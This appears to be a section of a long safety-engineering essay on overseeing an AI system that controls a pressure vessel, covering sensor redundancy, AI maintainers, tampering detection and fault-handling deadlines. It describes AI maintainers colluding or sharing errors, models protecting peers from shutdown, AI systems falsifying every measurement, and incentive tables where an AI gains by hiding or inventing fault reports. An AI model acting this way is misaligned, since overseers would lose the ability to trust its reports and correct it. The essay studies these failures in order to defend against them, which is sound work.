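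An AI maintainer is in a similar position if an honest test report would lead the company to shut down the acting AI system. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers warned that agents might be reluctant to flag system failures. The experiments were artificial, and the most striking figures come from the most favourable conditions, so nobody should expect 99.7% at a real plant. But they suggest a simple precaution. The models learned about their peers from files, prompts or memory notes. A company could therefore give the maintainer only the transmitter's readings and the reference pressures, without the history of its dealings with the acting AI system, and use a fixed rule to determine what follows from the result.

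### Two wrong answers that match

Two AI maintainers may miss the same faults even if they never coordinate. Suppose each misses a faulty transmitter 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both miss it 0.01% of the time. If the second misses 60% of the faults that the first misses, both miss it 0.6% of the time. The second maintainer then catches only 40% of the faults the first misses, when the company may have been counting on 99%.

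The 60% in this example is an assumption. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, report the same number for a slightly different measure, how often two models give the *same* wrong answer when both are wrong. They compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, so models choosing randomly among the wrong options would have matched a third of the time. In a larger comparison of 349 models, where most questions had nine wrong options, the models matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected by chance.

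It matters whether two wrong answers match, because different answers at least show that something is wrong. If one maintainer reports that the transmitter reads 0.5 bar high and the other that it reads 0.2 bar low, an engineer will investigate, but nobody will if both report 0.5 bar high. It's better to ask each maintainer for a number than to ask only whether the transmitter works, because that question has just one wrong answer and two mistaken maintainers will always agree on it. If both maintainers were wrong in 0.6% of cases and gave matching wrong numbers in 60% of those, the error would go unnoticed in 0.36% of cases.

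Kim and colleagues also studied models that grade other models. A grader marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake, so it tends to overrate models that are less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. A maintainer from the same developer as the acting AI system may therefore accept that system's diagnoses too readily.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the right answer didn't always win the vote, because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and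 found 160 that every model got wrong.

All of these are exam questions, and mistakes about transmitters may overlap more or less than mistakes about law. A company could measure the overlap by giving both maintainers records that contain deliberate faults. But if each maintainer misses only 1% of faults, the company would need about 10,000 faults to get 100 that the first maintainer missed, which is feasible in a simulator but not with real transmitters. Until someone measures the overlap, a safety case has no basis for multiplying 1% by 1% to estimate how often both maintainers miss the same fault, and three copies of one model should count as a single maintainer in any rule that requires two approvals out of three.

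### Drexler's case for many narrow systems

Eric Drexler offers a more hopeful view of collusion in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argues that people don't have to build one highly capable system with broad goals, because many systems with bounded tasks can provide the same abilities. These systems could deceive people together only if every system able to expose the deception took part. Each would need something to gain, a way of knowing what the others will do, and a reason to rely on them. Designers can make this harder by training the systems differently, giving them different information, clearing their memories between tasks, and rewarding them for finding one another's mistakes. People could then get reliable work from the group without trusting any single member.

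The argument depends on how independent the systems are. As with human maintainers, a single influence on all of them can outweigh the benefit of having several. If there were a 20% chance that something common to their training made every reviewer go along with a deception, adding reviewers would never bring the risk below 20%.

Using a different AI model as the maintainer may not provide much independence. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different companies and have different designs. Models may therefore become less diverse as they improve, without anybody intending it. Every model in the peer-preservation study also protected its peers, although the models came from several developers in two countries. If sufficiently capable systems can predict each other's reasoning, they may be able to coordinate without a communication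 channel.

Another objection is that companies usually create a "narrow" maintainer by buying a general model and giving it narrow instructions. Such a maintainer still has general knowledge of shutdowns, the acting AI system's probable goals and how other AI systems tend to reason. A small model trained only to compare pressure readings would fit Drexler's description much better, but it couldn't look up a procedure or order a part.

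Drexler has a reasonable reply to the peer-preservation results. The models in those experiments had a record of their relationship with the peer, and some had the means to disable its shutdown. His approach would withhold both, so the experiments show what happens without his precautions more than whether those precautions work. I find no comparable answer to the problem of shared errors, which can occur without motive, trust or communication. His argument is best read as advice on how to arrange a group of AI maintainers, and a company that follows it still can't assume that their failures are independent.

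### Different makers, closed channels, fixed rules and people

Buying the second maintainer from a different developer is an obvious precaution that might reduce matching errors. In Kim and colleagues' larger comparison, sharing a company was associated with about 7 percentage points more matching errors, and sharing a basic design with about 8 more. When two models of average accuracy shared neither, their errors still matched about 40% of the time, roughly three times the rate expected by chance. Different training data might help more, but developers draw on much of the same public text. Using a different developer at least prevents the acting AI system from treating itself as a perfect copy of the maintainer.

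Closing the channels between maintainers prevents open collusion and makes it harder for one agent to route requests through another. It has no effect on shared errors or on agents that reason alike. Closing every channel is also difficult, because two maintainers that never exchange messages may still write to the same calibration log. Maintainers can signal each other even through a channel that carries only "pass" or "fail" if both already know what the signal means.

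Simple checks that don't learn are the best protection against collusion, since an AI system can't persuade a fixed rule or trade favours with it. ConfGuard's two checks and a third for the origin of data together take about 0.1 milliseconds per decision. For the vessel, a rule could block a transmitter's return to service unless an outside gauge shows that the shutdown happened between 9.9 and 10.1 bar. Such a rule covers only the cases its designers thought of, and the 88% result shows that it needs data that neither the maintainer nor the acting AI system can influence.

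A person should decide on the remaining steps, which nobody can undo. These can be hard to recognise. Software like L3M checks whether it can restore the previous state, and by that test a change to a transmitter's zero point is reversible, because a technician can restore it in a minute. But restoring it doesn't help if the vessel bursts during the hour when the setting is wrong. A person should therefore approve any change to the shutdown transmitter, however easy it is to reverse. That person should also see the raw gauge readings, because a summary from an AI maintainer would again create the problem of persuasion.

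People can also review only a limited number of cases. If a company makes one maintenance decision a day for each of 1,000 vessels and refers 2.7% of them to a person, that is 27 cases a day, or 13.5 hours of work at half an hour each. Arunkumar and colleagues found that an attacker seeking only to cause disruption could force ConfGuard to refer 96.1% of cases. The same company would then face 961 cases a day and about 480 hours of work, a full eight-hour day for 60 people. Arunkumar and colleagues have no defence against this attack, though they point out that it is easy to notice. Before it relies on human approval, the company has to decide what happens to vessels whose cases nobody has reviewed yet.

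## Several instruments with separate owners

With only one shutdown transmitter, a single false reading can leave the pressure vessel unprotected, however carefully the company chooses the maintainer. If the company fits three transmitters and somebody makes one read 8 bar while the other two read 11, anyone who compares the readings can see that something is wrong, even without knowing the true pressure.

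### Two out of three

Under two-out-of-three voting, the heat goes off when at least two of the three transmitters read above 10 bar, which happens exactly when the middle reading is above 10 bar. If two transmitters each read within 0.1 bar of the true pressure, the middle reading is also within 0.1 bar, whatever the third transmitter reads, because the middle reading is either one of those two readings or lies between them.

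The table compares this rule with the alternatives. The last column assumes that each transmitter is blind with probability 0.004, independently of the others.

| The heat goes off when | False low readings needed to prevent a shutdown | False high readings needed to force one | Chance that the vessel is unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only transmitter reads high | 1 | 1 | 0.4% |
| Any one of three reads high | 3 | 1 | 0.0000064% |
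| Two of three read high | 2 | 2 | 0.005% |
| All three read high | 1 | 3 | 1.2% |

For two out of three, the chance is 3 × 0.004² × 0.996 + 0.004³, or about 0.00005. That is 25 minutes a year, compared with 35 hours for a single transmitter. An AI system rewarded for output gains only from low readings, which is a reason to prefer the "any one" rule as a defence against it. However, that rule also stops the vessel whenever one transmitter wrongly reads high, and staff tired of needless shutdowns may disconnect the transmitter that causes them.

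The test dates also matter. If the contractor tests all three transmitters on the same day each year, they are all most likely to be blind just before the next test, and the average chance rises to 0.0064%. Spacing the tests four months apart reduces it to about 0.0043%.

Continuously comparing the readings also reveals many faults sooner. If one transmitter freezes, the mismatch shows as soon as the pressure changes and the other two readings change with it, whereas a single transmitter could stay frozen unnoticed until the annual test. Comparison still misses a fault that appears only at high pressure. The results should go to the maintainers and not to the acting AI system, which could otherwise learn when one more fault would leave the vessel unprotected.

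### How many false sensors a plant can tolerate

Voting requires instruments that measure the same thing. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, treat the general case, in which p sensors may measure different quantities. The state x is a list of quantities such as pressure and temperature, and the plant follows

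x(t+1) = A x(t), y(t) = C x(t) + e(t).

The matrix A describes how the plant changes from one step to the next, C describes what uncompromised sensors would read, and e(t) is what an attacker adds to the readings. The attacker can add any number to the readings of at most q sensors, and those sensors stay the same over time. Someone who knows A and C, but not which sensors are compromised, has to work out the starting state from several successive readings.

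This is possible exactly when any two different starting states would give different honest readings on more than 2q sensors at some point. Suppose q is 1 and two states, a and b, give different readings on only two sensors. If the first sensor's reading fits state a and the second's fits state b, then either the plant is in state a and the second sensor is false, or it is in state b and the first is false. We can't tell which from the readings, but we could if the two states also differed on a third sensor.

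The false sensors must therefore always be fewer than half of the total, which allows at most one of three, one of four or two of five. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all choices of A and C reach this maximum, but real plants can be exceptions because their matrices contain exact zeros wherever one quantity doesn't affect another. For example, suppose the vessel has three pressure transmitters and one thermometer. If temperature had no effect on pressure, nobody could correct a false thermometer. Since heat does raise the pressure, the history of pressure readings shows roughly what the temperature must have been, which exposes the false thermometer. Sensors of different quantities can therefore check one another, and false readings must fit the physics of the plant to go undetected.

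The best way to recover the state is to look for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain all the readings, though this can take impractically long for large plants. A faster method minimises the total size of the discrepancies but works only under stricter conditions. For three transmitters that each read the same pressure once, it picks the middle reading, so two-out-of-three voting is a special case.

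The theorem assumes noiseless readings and a plant whose behaviour is linear and exactly known. *Secure State Estimation* (2015) covers noisy readings, where an attacker can hide a small falsification within the ordinary error. The calculation also needs an untampered record of the commands the acting AI system gave. Fawzi and colleagues show that engineers can choose a control law, the rule that turns the plant's state into commands, that raises the number of corrupted sensors the calculation can correct for. An acting AI system that chooses the control law could presumably lower that number, even if it is banned from touching the sensors.

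### When three are not enough

In 1980, Pease, Shostak and Lamport published a different requirement, for what is now called Byzantine agreement. Several computers exchange messages, and those working correctly must all reach the same decision even if up to f others send conflicting messages to different recipients. If the messages are unsigned, agreement needs at least 3f + 1 computers, so tolerating one faulty computer takes four.

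With three computers, A might receive a pressure reading of 8 bar from B, while C reports to A that B's reading was 11 bar. Either B sent different readings to A and C, or C relayed B's reading incorrectly, and A can't determine which.

This problem doesn't arise when one reliable relay is wired directly to all three transmitters. Each transmitter then has only one receiver, so three transmitters are enough to tolerate one false reading. Likewise, 2f + 1 was enough for the maintainers' approvals because a lock counted them correctly. The larger number, 3f + 1, applies if the company replaces the relay with several controllers that must agree over a network. Unforgeable signatures would let A check what B sent to C, and three controllers could then tolerate one that sends false messages, if messages arrive within a known time. If delays can be arbitrarily long, the requirement returns to 3f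 + 1 even with signatures.

Engineers can also avoid the network by having each transmitter open its own set of electrical contacts, wired so that current reaches the heater only while at least two sets are closed. No computer has to count votes, so nobody can reprogram the count.

### One event, three blind transmitters

All these results assume a limit on how many instruments are false at once. A common-cause failure, in which one event disables several instruments, can break that limit immediately. Engineers often model it by assuming that a fixed share of each instrument's failures, written β, strikes all of them together. If β is 10%, each transmitter is blind with probability 0.0036 for reasons of its own, and all three are blind together with probability 0.0004. The chance that at least two are blind is then about

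0.0004 + 3 × 0.0036² ≈ 0.00044,

or nearly four hours a year. This is roughly nine times the figure for independent failures, and shared causes account for about 90% of it.

Adding transmitters barely helps. Using five with a majority vote lowers the chance only from 0.00044 to 0.00040, while keeping three and halving β to 5% lowers it to 0.00024. The "any one of three" rule would be about 750 times better than two out of three if failures were independent, but here it is only about 10% better.

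The 10% is illustrative. As with the 0.4%, maintenance records can supply a figure for wear and accidents, but not for interference by the acting AI system. If process heat makes all three transmitters read low, the AI system can trigger this common-cause failure by raising the heat.

### What separate owners add

Three identical transmitters managed by one contractor protect the vessel against a cracked seal in one of them, but hardly protect it against the contractor. If each transmitter has a different owner, the acting AI system has to win over at least two owners, just as it had to win over two maintainers when a change needed both their approvals.

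Separate ownership also makes it harder to suppress a disagreement between instruments. A single owner who finds that one transmitter reads differently from the others can adjust it to match, even if it was the only accurate one. If another company owns that transmitter, that company will want to know why the reading is thought to be wrong.

Each kind of separation removes a different common cause.

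| What differs between the instruments | A shared failure it prevents | A shared failure that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers | One technician leaves all three valves shut | A false service bulletin misleads everyone |
| Suppliers | A faulty software update blinds every transmitter | Both suppliers buy the same sensing chip |
| Physical principles | Heat shifts all the electronics in the same direction | The pipe leading to all three blocks |
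| Reporting lines | The production manager postpones every test | The company's owner orders all the tests postponed |

At the vessel, the plant's contractor could keep one electronic transmitter and the insurer could own another from a different manufacturer. The third instrument could be a mechanical switch that opens when pressure compresses a spring, and an inspector from the safety regulator could hold its key. If process heat lowered both electronic readings by 0.8 bar, it would probably affect the spring differently, so the instruments would disagree. But the two false readings would still be the majority in a vote, so an engineer who expects heat to affect the electronics should let the mechanical switch shut off the heater by itself.

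### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

People who work separately don't necessarily make separate mistakes. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this directly. Engineers had proposed running several versions of a program, written by different people, and using the output that most versions agreed on. Forms of this method were already in use, for example in the wing-flap controls of the Airbus A310.

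Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from the same specification, for a simplified anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their output with that of a program that had already been through several million tests.

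Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight of them failed at once. Independent programs would have had less than a one in ten billion chance of a single eight-way failure in the million inputs, even at the highest failure rates these figures permit. Ganssle, a writer on embedded systems, quotes the formal conclusion that independence can be rejected at the 99% confidence level.

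A likely reason is that some parts of the problem were hard for everybody. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers what they had found hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

The experiment covered one problem, and its programmers were students, most with only a few months' work experience. Supporters of the method attacked it, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused some of them of misdescribing it. The result shows that nobody can calculate the benefit of voting by multiplying failure rates. Voting can still help, since a majority can correct any failure that only a minority share. The question is current again because language models have made extra versions cheap, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out, and language models also tend to share errors.

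Knight and Leveson found a related flaw in two earlier experiments, which had counted an answer as correct whenever the versions agreed and so could not have detected a shared mistake. Operators who check a plant's three transmitters only against one another will likewise miss an error that all three share, so they need an outside gauge to detect it.

### When every measurement is false

If the acting AI system can falsify all three readings consistently, they will show the same safe pressure and a vote among them will not reveal the problem. Detecting it requires evidence other than disagreement between the readings.

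In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research built four datasets to test tampering detectors. Each example contains a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a hidden true answer. In a *trusted* set of simple examples, the measurements always match the truth. In a larger *untrusted* set, some examples are *fake positives*, where every measurement is positive but the desired outcome didn't happen. A detector learns from the texts and measurements, without the true answers for the untrusted set. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing gives 0.5.

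| Dataset | What the measurements check | How all of them can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether a short program leaves a "diamond" in a list, judged by shine, hardness and printed description | The program removes the diamond, leaves an equally hard rock and overwrites the other two checks |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story earns its target profit, judged by three audits | The AI forges the bank's website and the transaction records |
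| Text properties | Whether a text meets a condition that triggers three edits | Other conditions trigger similar edits |
| Function correctness | Whether a program is correct, judged by its tests | The program passes the listed tests but fails on other inputs |

The most successful technique uses failed tampering. The researchers first train a language model to predict the measurements. To predict them well on the diamond programs, the model probably has to keep track of whether the diamond is really there. They then train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to tell trusted examples from untrusted ones in which the measurements disagree. In the diamond data, the measurements disagree in 3,000 of the 20,000 untrusted examples. Finally, they apply the probe to examples in which every measurement is positive, hoping that complete tampering looks like partial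 tampering inside the model.

A companion post, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, explains the reasoning with an example of two cameras watching a diamond. If an AI system hacks only one camera, their footage doesn't match. After a clumsy theft, the footage does match, because both cameras show an empty vault.

This probe did best on most datasets but worse than simple baselines on function correctness. For the diamond data, the paper's text says that no technique came close to a detector trained on the true answers, but its summary table shows four that did. On the other three datasets, a large gap clearly remained.

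The tests were also easier than a real plant in one respect, because the researchers created the tampering themselves and no AI system was trying to evade the probe. If one action always falsifies all three transmitters' readings at once, there are no partial failures to learn from. Using instruments that work on different physical principles also helps here, since a single action is less likely to affect a spring and an electronic transmitter in the same way.

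A reviewer of the post objects that nobody can build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks people want AI systems to do. This seems right for tasks like judging whether a research plan is sound. Such measurements are much easier to build for a vessel's pressure.

### Later attempts at detection

Few researchers have taken up the benchmark. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, report competitive results on it without using any measurements from the untrusted set. Their method trains several classifiers that all fit the trusted examples but confidently disagree on some of the new ones. In the diamond data, "the diamond is there" and "all the measurements are positive" always agree on trusted examples but not elsewhere, so one classifier can learn the first and another the second. Someone still has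 to use a few examples with known answers to find out which classifier learned which. At the vessel, that would mean stopping for a few checks with an outside gauge. The techniques that the method matched had also left much of the problem unsolved.

Related work looks for any unusual process inside a model. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes finding the normal reason readings look good on untampered examples, then testing whether that reason still applies to a new one. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) implement a version of this in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They make many small changes to a model's parameters and check whether its performance on a new input rises and falls with its performance on trusted inputs. A weak correlation suggests that the model is handling the new input differently.

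Their method scored at least 0.98, on the scale Roger and colleagues use, when tested on language models with planted backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger switches on). It is unclear whether tampering that a model learned by itself would be as easy to detect. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many detectors and found none that worked across all their models and tasks. They consider the approach potentially useful where the stakes are low, but the shutdown of a pressure vessel is high-stakes.

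Another option is to hide some of the instruments. In *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center considers a second set of sensors that the developers never ask the AI system to predict, but worries that a capable system could work out that these sensors exist and predict them anyway. A secret fourth transmitter would then add less protection than its owner expected.

### Seals and cameras in someone else's building

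Nuclear inspectors have relied on separately owned instruments for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states which have promised not to make nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material. The state or its operators run the plant and keep the accounts of nuclear material, and the IAEA installs its own instruments.

The IAEA's *seals* show whether anyone has opened a container. The traditional metal seal has unique marks inside, which the agency photographs before use and compares when the seal comes back. Newer electronic seals send light around a fibre-optic loop and record the time whenever someone opens it. The agency's cameras sit in housings that reveal tampering, carry their own batteries and digitally sign their images. Like the vessel's numbered seal, these devices are meant to reveal interference, because the agency can't prevent it in a building that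 somebody else controls.

Where the material would be hard for inspectors to measure again, the IAEA can cover each plausible removal route with two devices that have no common way of failing or being defeated, such as a seal and a camera. Two seals of the same type wouldn't qualify. The same reasoning favours using a spring alongside an electronic transmitter.

Separate instruments cost money and take up space, so the IAEA sometimes shares equipment with a plant's operator or with Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate. Sharing means a single fault can again affect both parties' measurements. If the signal is split inside a sealed cabinet, each party gets its own copy and the operator can't alter the IAEA's, but any error in the detector appears in both copies. The IAEA therefore has to check the detector independently, for example with its own reference source.

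The host can also remove the instruments. In December 2002 North Korea broke the IAEA's seals and disabled its cameras at the Yongbyon nuclear site, then expelled the inspectors. The site held about 8,000 spent fuel rods, and North Korea later announced that it had extracted plutonium from them. The instruments still gave warning, because the world knew within days what had happened, but the IAEA had no power to stop North Korea. A relay at the vessel, by contrast, can cut the heat as soon as a transmitter goes missing.

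Iran's case shows that an inspector can own a camera without controlling its recordings. From February 2021, Iran let some IAEA cameras keep running but held on to the recordings. In June 2022 it removed 27 cameras. The IAEA lost what it calls *continuity of knowledge*, the unbroken record that lets inspectors rely on earlier measurements without repeating them. Among other things, it could no longer track how many centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) Iran was making.

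Putting the cameras back can't restore that record. Inspectors can count the centrifuges a state shows them, but they can't tell whether any are missing without knowing how many it built while the cameras were gone. Similarly, after a gap in the vessel's readings, a new transmitter would measure the current pressure correctly but couldn't show whether overheating during the gap had weakened the vessel's wall.

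## What the AI system must do when an instrument fails

The acting AI system runs the pressure vessel all day, so it may be the first to notice that a safety instrument has failed. For example, it might raise the heat and see the pressure climb on its own transmitter while a shutdown transmitter stays at 6 bar. The access ban forbids it to fix the fault, even when the error is obvious and the correction would be honest. The company therefore has to decide in advance what the system should do instead, and it has five main options:

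- **Report** the fault to the maintainers and carry on as before.
- **Stop acting**, which means sending no more commands. At the vessel this could be dangerous, because the heater would stay at its last setting.
- **Move to a safe state** by turning off the heat and letting the pressure fall.
- **Continue within tighter limits**, for instance at a heat too low to produce 10 bar.
- **Continue for a limited time on a substitute measurement**, such as a second transmitter.

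*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a model that engineers of critical systems often use for such choices. A system can be working properly, in error, in a safe or minimum-loss state, or in a state of loss. If the vessel has only one shutdown transmitter and it freezes, the vessel is in error, because the pressure is still normal but nothing would stop it from rising too far. Repairing the transmitter returns the vessel to normal, and turning off the heat puts it in a safe state, but reporting the fault leaves it in error until somebody acts on the report.

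### Repair or shut down within T

The core duty is that whenever someone or something detects a fault, within a time T either a maintainer has repaired the instrument or the process is in a safe state. If d is the moment of detection, then

for every time u ≥ d + T, the instrument is repaired at u or the process is in a safe state at u.

"Repaired" means a maintainer has fixed or replaced the instrument and tested it since d. The condition covers every moment after the deadline because otherwise the AI system could turn the heat off for a minute and turn it back on with the transmitter still broken.

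This duty is much easier to check than the access ban. It concerns one run of the plant at a time, so a complete and accurate log is enough to show whether the duty was met. A simple timer can also enforce it. Detecting the failure starts the timer, only a maintainer's key can reset it, and a relay cuts the heat when the timer runs out. If cooling the vessel takes an hour and T is eight hours, the timer must run out after seven.

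The right length for T depends partly on how quickly faults are found, because shortening T achieves little when detection is slow. With 0.008 hidden failures a year and only the annual test to find them, allowing three more days of operation during each repair raises the blind share from 0.4% to about 0.407%. If continuous comparison with another instrument finds each fault within a day, the blind share falls to about 0.009%, and the three days of repair account for three quarters of it.

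These figures rest on the assumption that all blind hours are equally dangerous, which is false if the AI system knows about the fault and can wait for the repair period to do something hazardous. With a single shutdown transmitter, T should be no longer than a controlled cool-down takes.

### Tripping or bypassing one of three transmitters

A vessel with three shutdown transmitters can wait longer if the maintainers treat the failed one correctly. Under two-out-of-three voting, they can *bypass* it, so it never counts as a vote for shutdown, or *trip* it, so it always does. The figures below assume that each working transmitter is unable to detect a dangerous condition 0.4% of the time, independently of the others.

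| Third transmitter | The heat goes off when | Chance that the vessel is unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| In service | Any two of the three read high | 0.005% |
| Bypassed, or stuck low without anyone knowing | Both of the others read high | 0.8% |
| Tripped | Either of the others reads high | 0.0016% |

Tripping the failed transmitter makes a missed shutdown less likely than it was when all three were in service, but a single false high reading now shuts the vessel down. If each transmitter reads falsely high once in ten years, the chance of a needless shutdown is 0.16% during a three-day repair and 18% if the transmitter stays broken for a year. This gives the plant's managers a reason to get it repaired, and the vessel stays protected in the meantime.

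### Deadlines at nuclear plants

Nuclear plants use this method. A plant's *technical specifications* are the operating limits in its licence, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes standard versions for different reactor designs. The version for Westinghouse reactors, *Westinghouse STS*, includes rules for the instruments that start a reactor's emergency equipment. For many of these instruments, if one channel (a sensor and its electronics) fails, the operators must trip it within 72 hours, or within a time the plant calculates from its own risk analysis. If they miss the deadline, the reactor must reach hot standby within six hours and, for most functions, hot shutdown within twelve.

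Operators must bypass some failed channels instead of tripping them. Tripping a failed channel that measures pressure in the containment building, for example, might do harm, because a false signal could set off water sprays. Extra channels make a bypass safer. Under NRC's *Changes Related to LCO 3.3.1, Reactor Trip System (RTS) Instrumentation* (2014), the AP1000, a newer reactor that generally has four channels for each function, may keep running with a failed channel either bypassed or tripped. If any two high readings out of four can shut down the reactor, then with one channel bypassed, any two of the remaining three still can.

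The 72 hours come from a calculation. According to a document published by the NRC, a reviewer in 2002 questioned an increase from 12 to 78 hours for one type of channel. The reply cited a risk analysis that had covered 72 hours to trip the channel and six more to reach standby. Such an analysis normally assumes that an instrument failure doesn't make dangerous events more likely. That assumption is reasonable for an honest crew, but an AI system that can learn of the failure might make those events more likely. The vessel's logic could trip a suspect transmitter within seconds, so there is little reason to give the AI system three days.

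Nuclear rules also cover combinations of failures that nobody listed. A 1980 NRC text gives the default when no action is specified as hot standby within one hour and hot shutdown within the next six. The vessel needs a similar default. If two transmitters fail at once and the procedure covers only a single failure, the heat should go off.

### Repair deadlines for aircraft

An airline may fly with some broken equipment if its *minimum equipment list* allows it. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023), each item on the list normally has a repair category. The airline has three days to repair a category B item, ten for C and 120 for D, while category A items have their own intervals. Here too the default is strict, because anything that affects airworthiness and isn't on the list must work before the aircraft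 takes off.

Permission often comes with tighter limits. For example, an aircraft with broken de-icing equipment may fly if it stays out of icing conditions, and one without a landing light may fly by day. A similar rule for the vessel would allow low heat but not full heat while a transmitter is out of service.

The rule's weak point is that recording a fault late postpones the repair deadline. The FAA defines the day of discovery as the day somebody records the malfunction in the maintenance record or logbook, and starts counting the next day. If a mechanic records a category B fault on 26 January, the airline has until the end of 29 January to repair it. A crew that notices the fault on the 24th but records it on the 26th gains two days. If only an AI system's own report could start the timer at the vessel, the system could postpone the deadline indefinitely by delaying its report.

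### When there is no safe state

The minimum equipment list applies before takeoff, when the aircraft is still in a safe state. An aircraft in flight can't stop, and its crew can't return it to a safe state within minutes, so the timed requirement has to change. Within T, the aircraft must switch to a way of flying that doesn't depend on the failed instrument, and within a longer time L it must land. If the remaining instrument fails once in 10,000 hours and the nearest airport is three hours away, there is a 0.03% chance of losing that one too. Engineers have to decide before the flight whether this risk is acceptable, because nobody can add an instrument in the air.

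In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute the accidents to a failure to account for how likely and how hazardous a single sensor fault was. The aircraft had a second sensor of the same type, and Boeing's revised software doesn't activate if the two disagree. The right duty here was to stop acting on the faulty instrument and keep flying.

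*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) recommends combining caution with further measurement. If a self-driving car can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, it should slow down and move closer, where its cameras may recognise it. Similarly, an aircraft with a doubtful airspeed reading can fly at a known engine power and pitch while the crew compares other instruments.

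Pausing a software agent usually puts it in a safe state. But an agent that stops halfway through moving customer records between two databases because its log has failed may leave both unusable. Designers can reduce this risk by dividing the work into short steps that either finish or undo themselves, and by checking that the log is working before each step.

### Replacing missing data with bad news

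A US power plant, by contrast, may keep running when its monitor has no valid reading for sulphur dioxide, but it must report a substitute value. eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, part of the Part 75 rules on smokestack monitors, requires higher substitute values as the monitor's record gets worse.

| Share of hours with valid data | Substitute for a short gap | Substitute for a longer gap |
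|---|---|---|
| At least 95% | Average of the hours before and after (gaps of up to 24 hours) | That average or the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
| 90% to 95% | Average of the hours before and after (gaps of up to 8 hours) | That average or the 95th percentile, whichever is higher |
| 80% to 90% | Highest of the last 720 valid hours | The same |
| Below 80% | The plant's maximum potential concentration | The same |

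Plants need allowances for what they report, so a neglected monitor soon becomes expensive. Another eCFR section lets a plant avoid substitution altogether by recording the data with a certified backup monitor, so plants also have a reason to keep one.

A plant could exploit the lenient first row. Suppose it normally emits 200 parts per million and can save money by emitting 800. If it arranged for the monitor to fail in short gaps totalling 5% of the year, or 438 hours, and emitted 800 only during those gaps, it would report 200 throughout. At a constant gas flow, its reported total would be about 13% below the true one. That would be illegal, and other rules and inspections might well expose it, but the substitution rule alone wouldn't remove the savings. The plant also calculates its own share of valid hours, according to eCFR's *Determination of monitor data availability for standard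 missing data procedures*, so somebody else should check that figure against the raw record.

### What each rule rewards

The same analysis applies to the vessel, which has one shutdown transmitter. Suppose again that normal heat earns the AI system 10 units a day, extra heat earns 12 if no shutdown follows, and a reduced heat that is safe even at the worst plausible pressure earns 6. An AI system that knows the transmitter has failed and doesn't report it can use extra heat and earn 12.

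| Rule after a fault report | Daily earnings after a report | Gain from hiding a real fault | Gain from causing or inventing a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop until repaired | 0 | +12 | −10 |
| Continue without the measurement | 12 | 0 | +2 |
| Assume the worst plausible reading and reduce the heat | 6 | +6 | −4 |
| Stop, but score each day of a confirmed fault as 10 | 10 | +2 | 0 if caused, −10 if invented |

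A duty to stop gives the AI system a strong reason to hide faults. Even a system that never used extra heat would lose 10 units a day by reporting a fault. Permission to continue removes that reason but rewards the system for operating without a working transmitter. The access ban should prevent the system from breaking the transmitter, but a system allowed to continue could get a working one taken out of service just by sending a false report.

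Assuming the worst reading removes the AI system's incentive to cause faults, because it gains nothing from a known fault. It only halves the gain from hiding faults, because nobody assumes the worst about a transmitter that seems to work. It also reduces output when the fault report is an honest mistake. A dozen day-long false alarms a year would reduce output by 48 units, or about 1.3% of a normal year's total, compared with 120 units under the duty to stop.

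The last row applies the idea behind path-specific objectives. The company gives up production while the transmitter is broken, but the AI system's score doesn't fall. Someone other than the AI system has to confirm the fault. The remaining 2 units come from the extra heat, and a hard limit on the heater's power would remove them.

Adding a penalty for hidden faults has a drawback, which is that the penalty must be large. If the system has a duty to stop when an instrument fails, hiding a three-day fault is worth 36 units to it, so with a 50% chance of discovery the penalty must exceed 72 units to deter this. Because the system can't always know about a fault, a large penalty for silence would teach it to report constantly.

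### Leaving detection to a separate monitor

To detect a fault in the shutdown transmitter, an AI system needs the same knowledge it would need to time a hazard so that the transmitter misses it. A system without that knowledge therefore can't report the fault. The obvious response is to have a separate monitor detect faults. The monitor would receive both the shutdown readings and the AI system's own pressure readings, and send alarms only to the maintainers and the relay.

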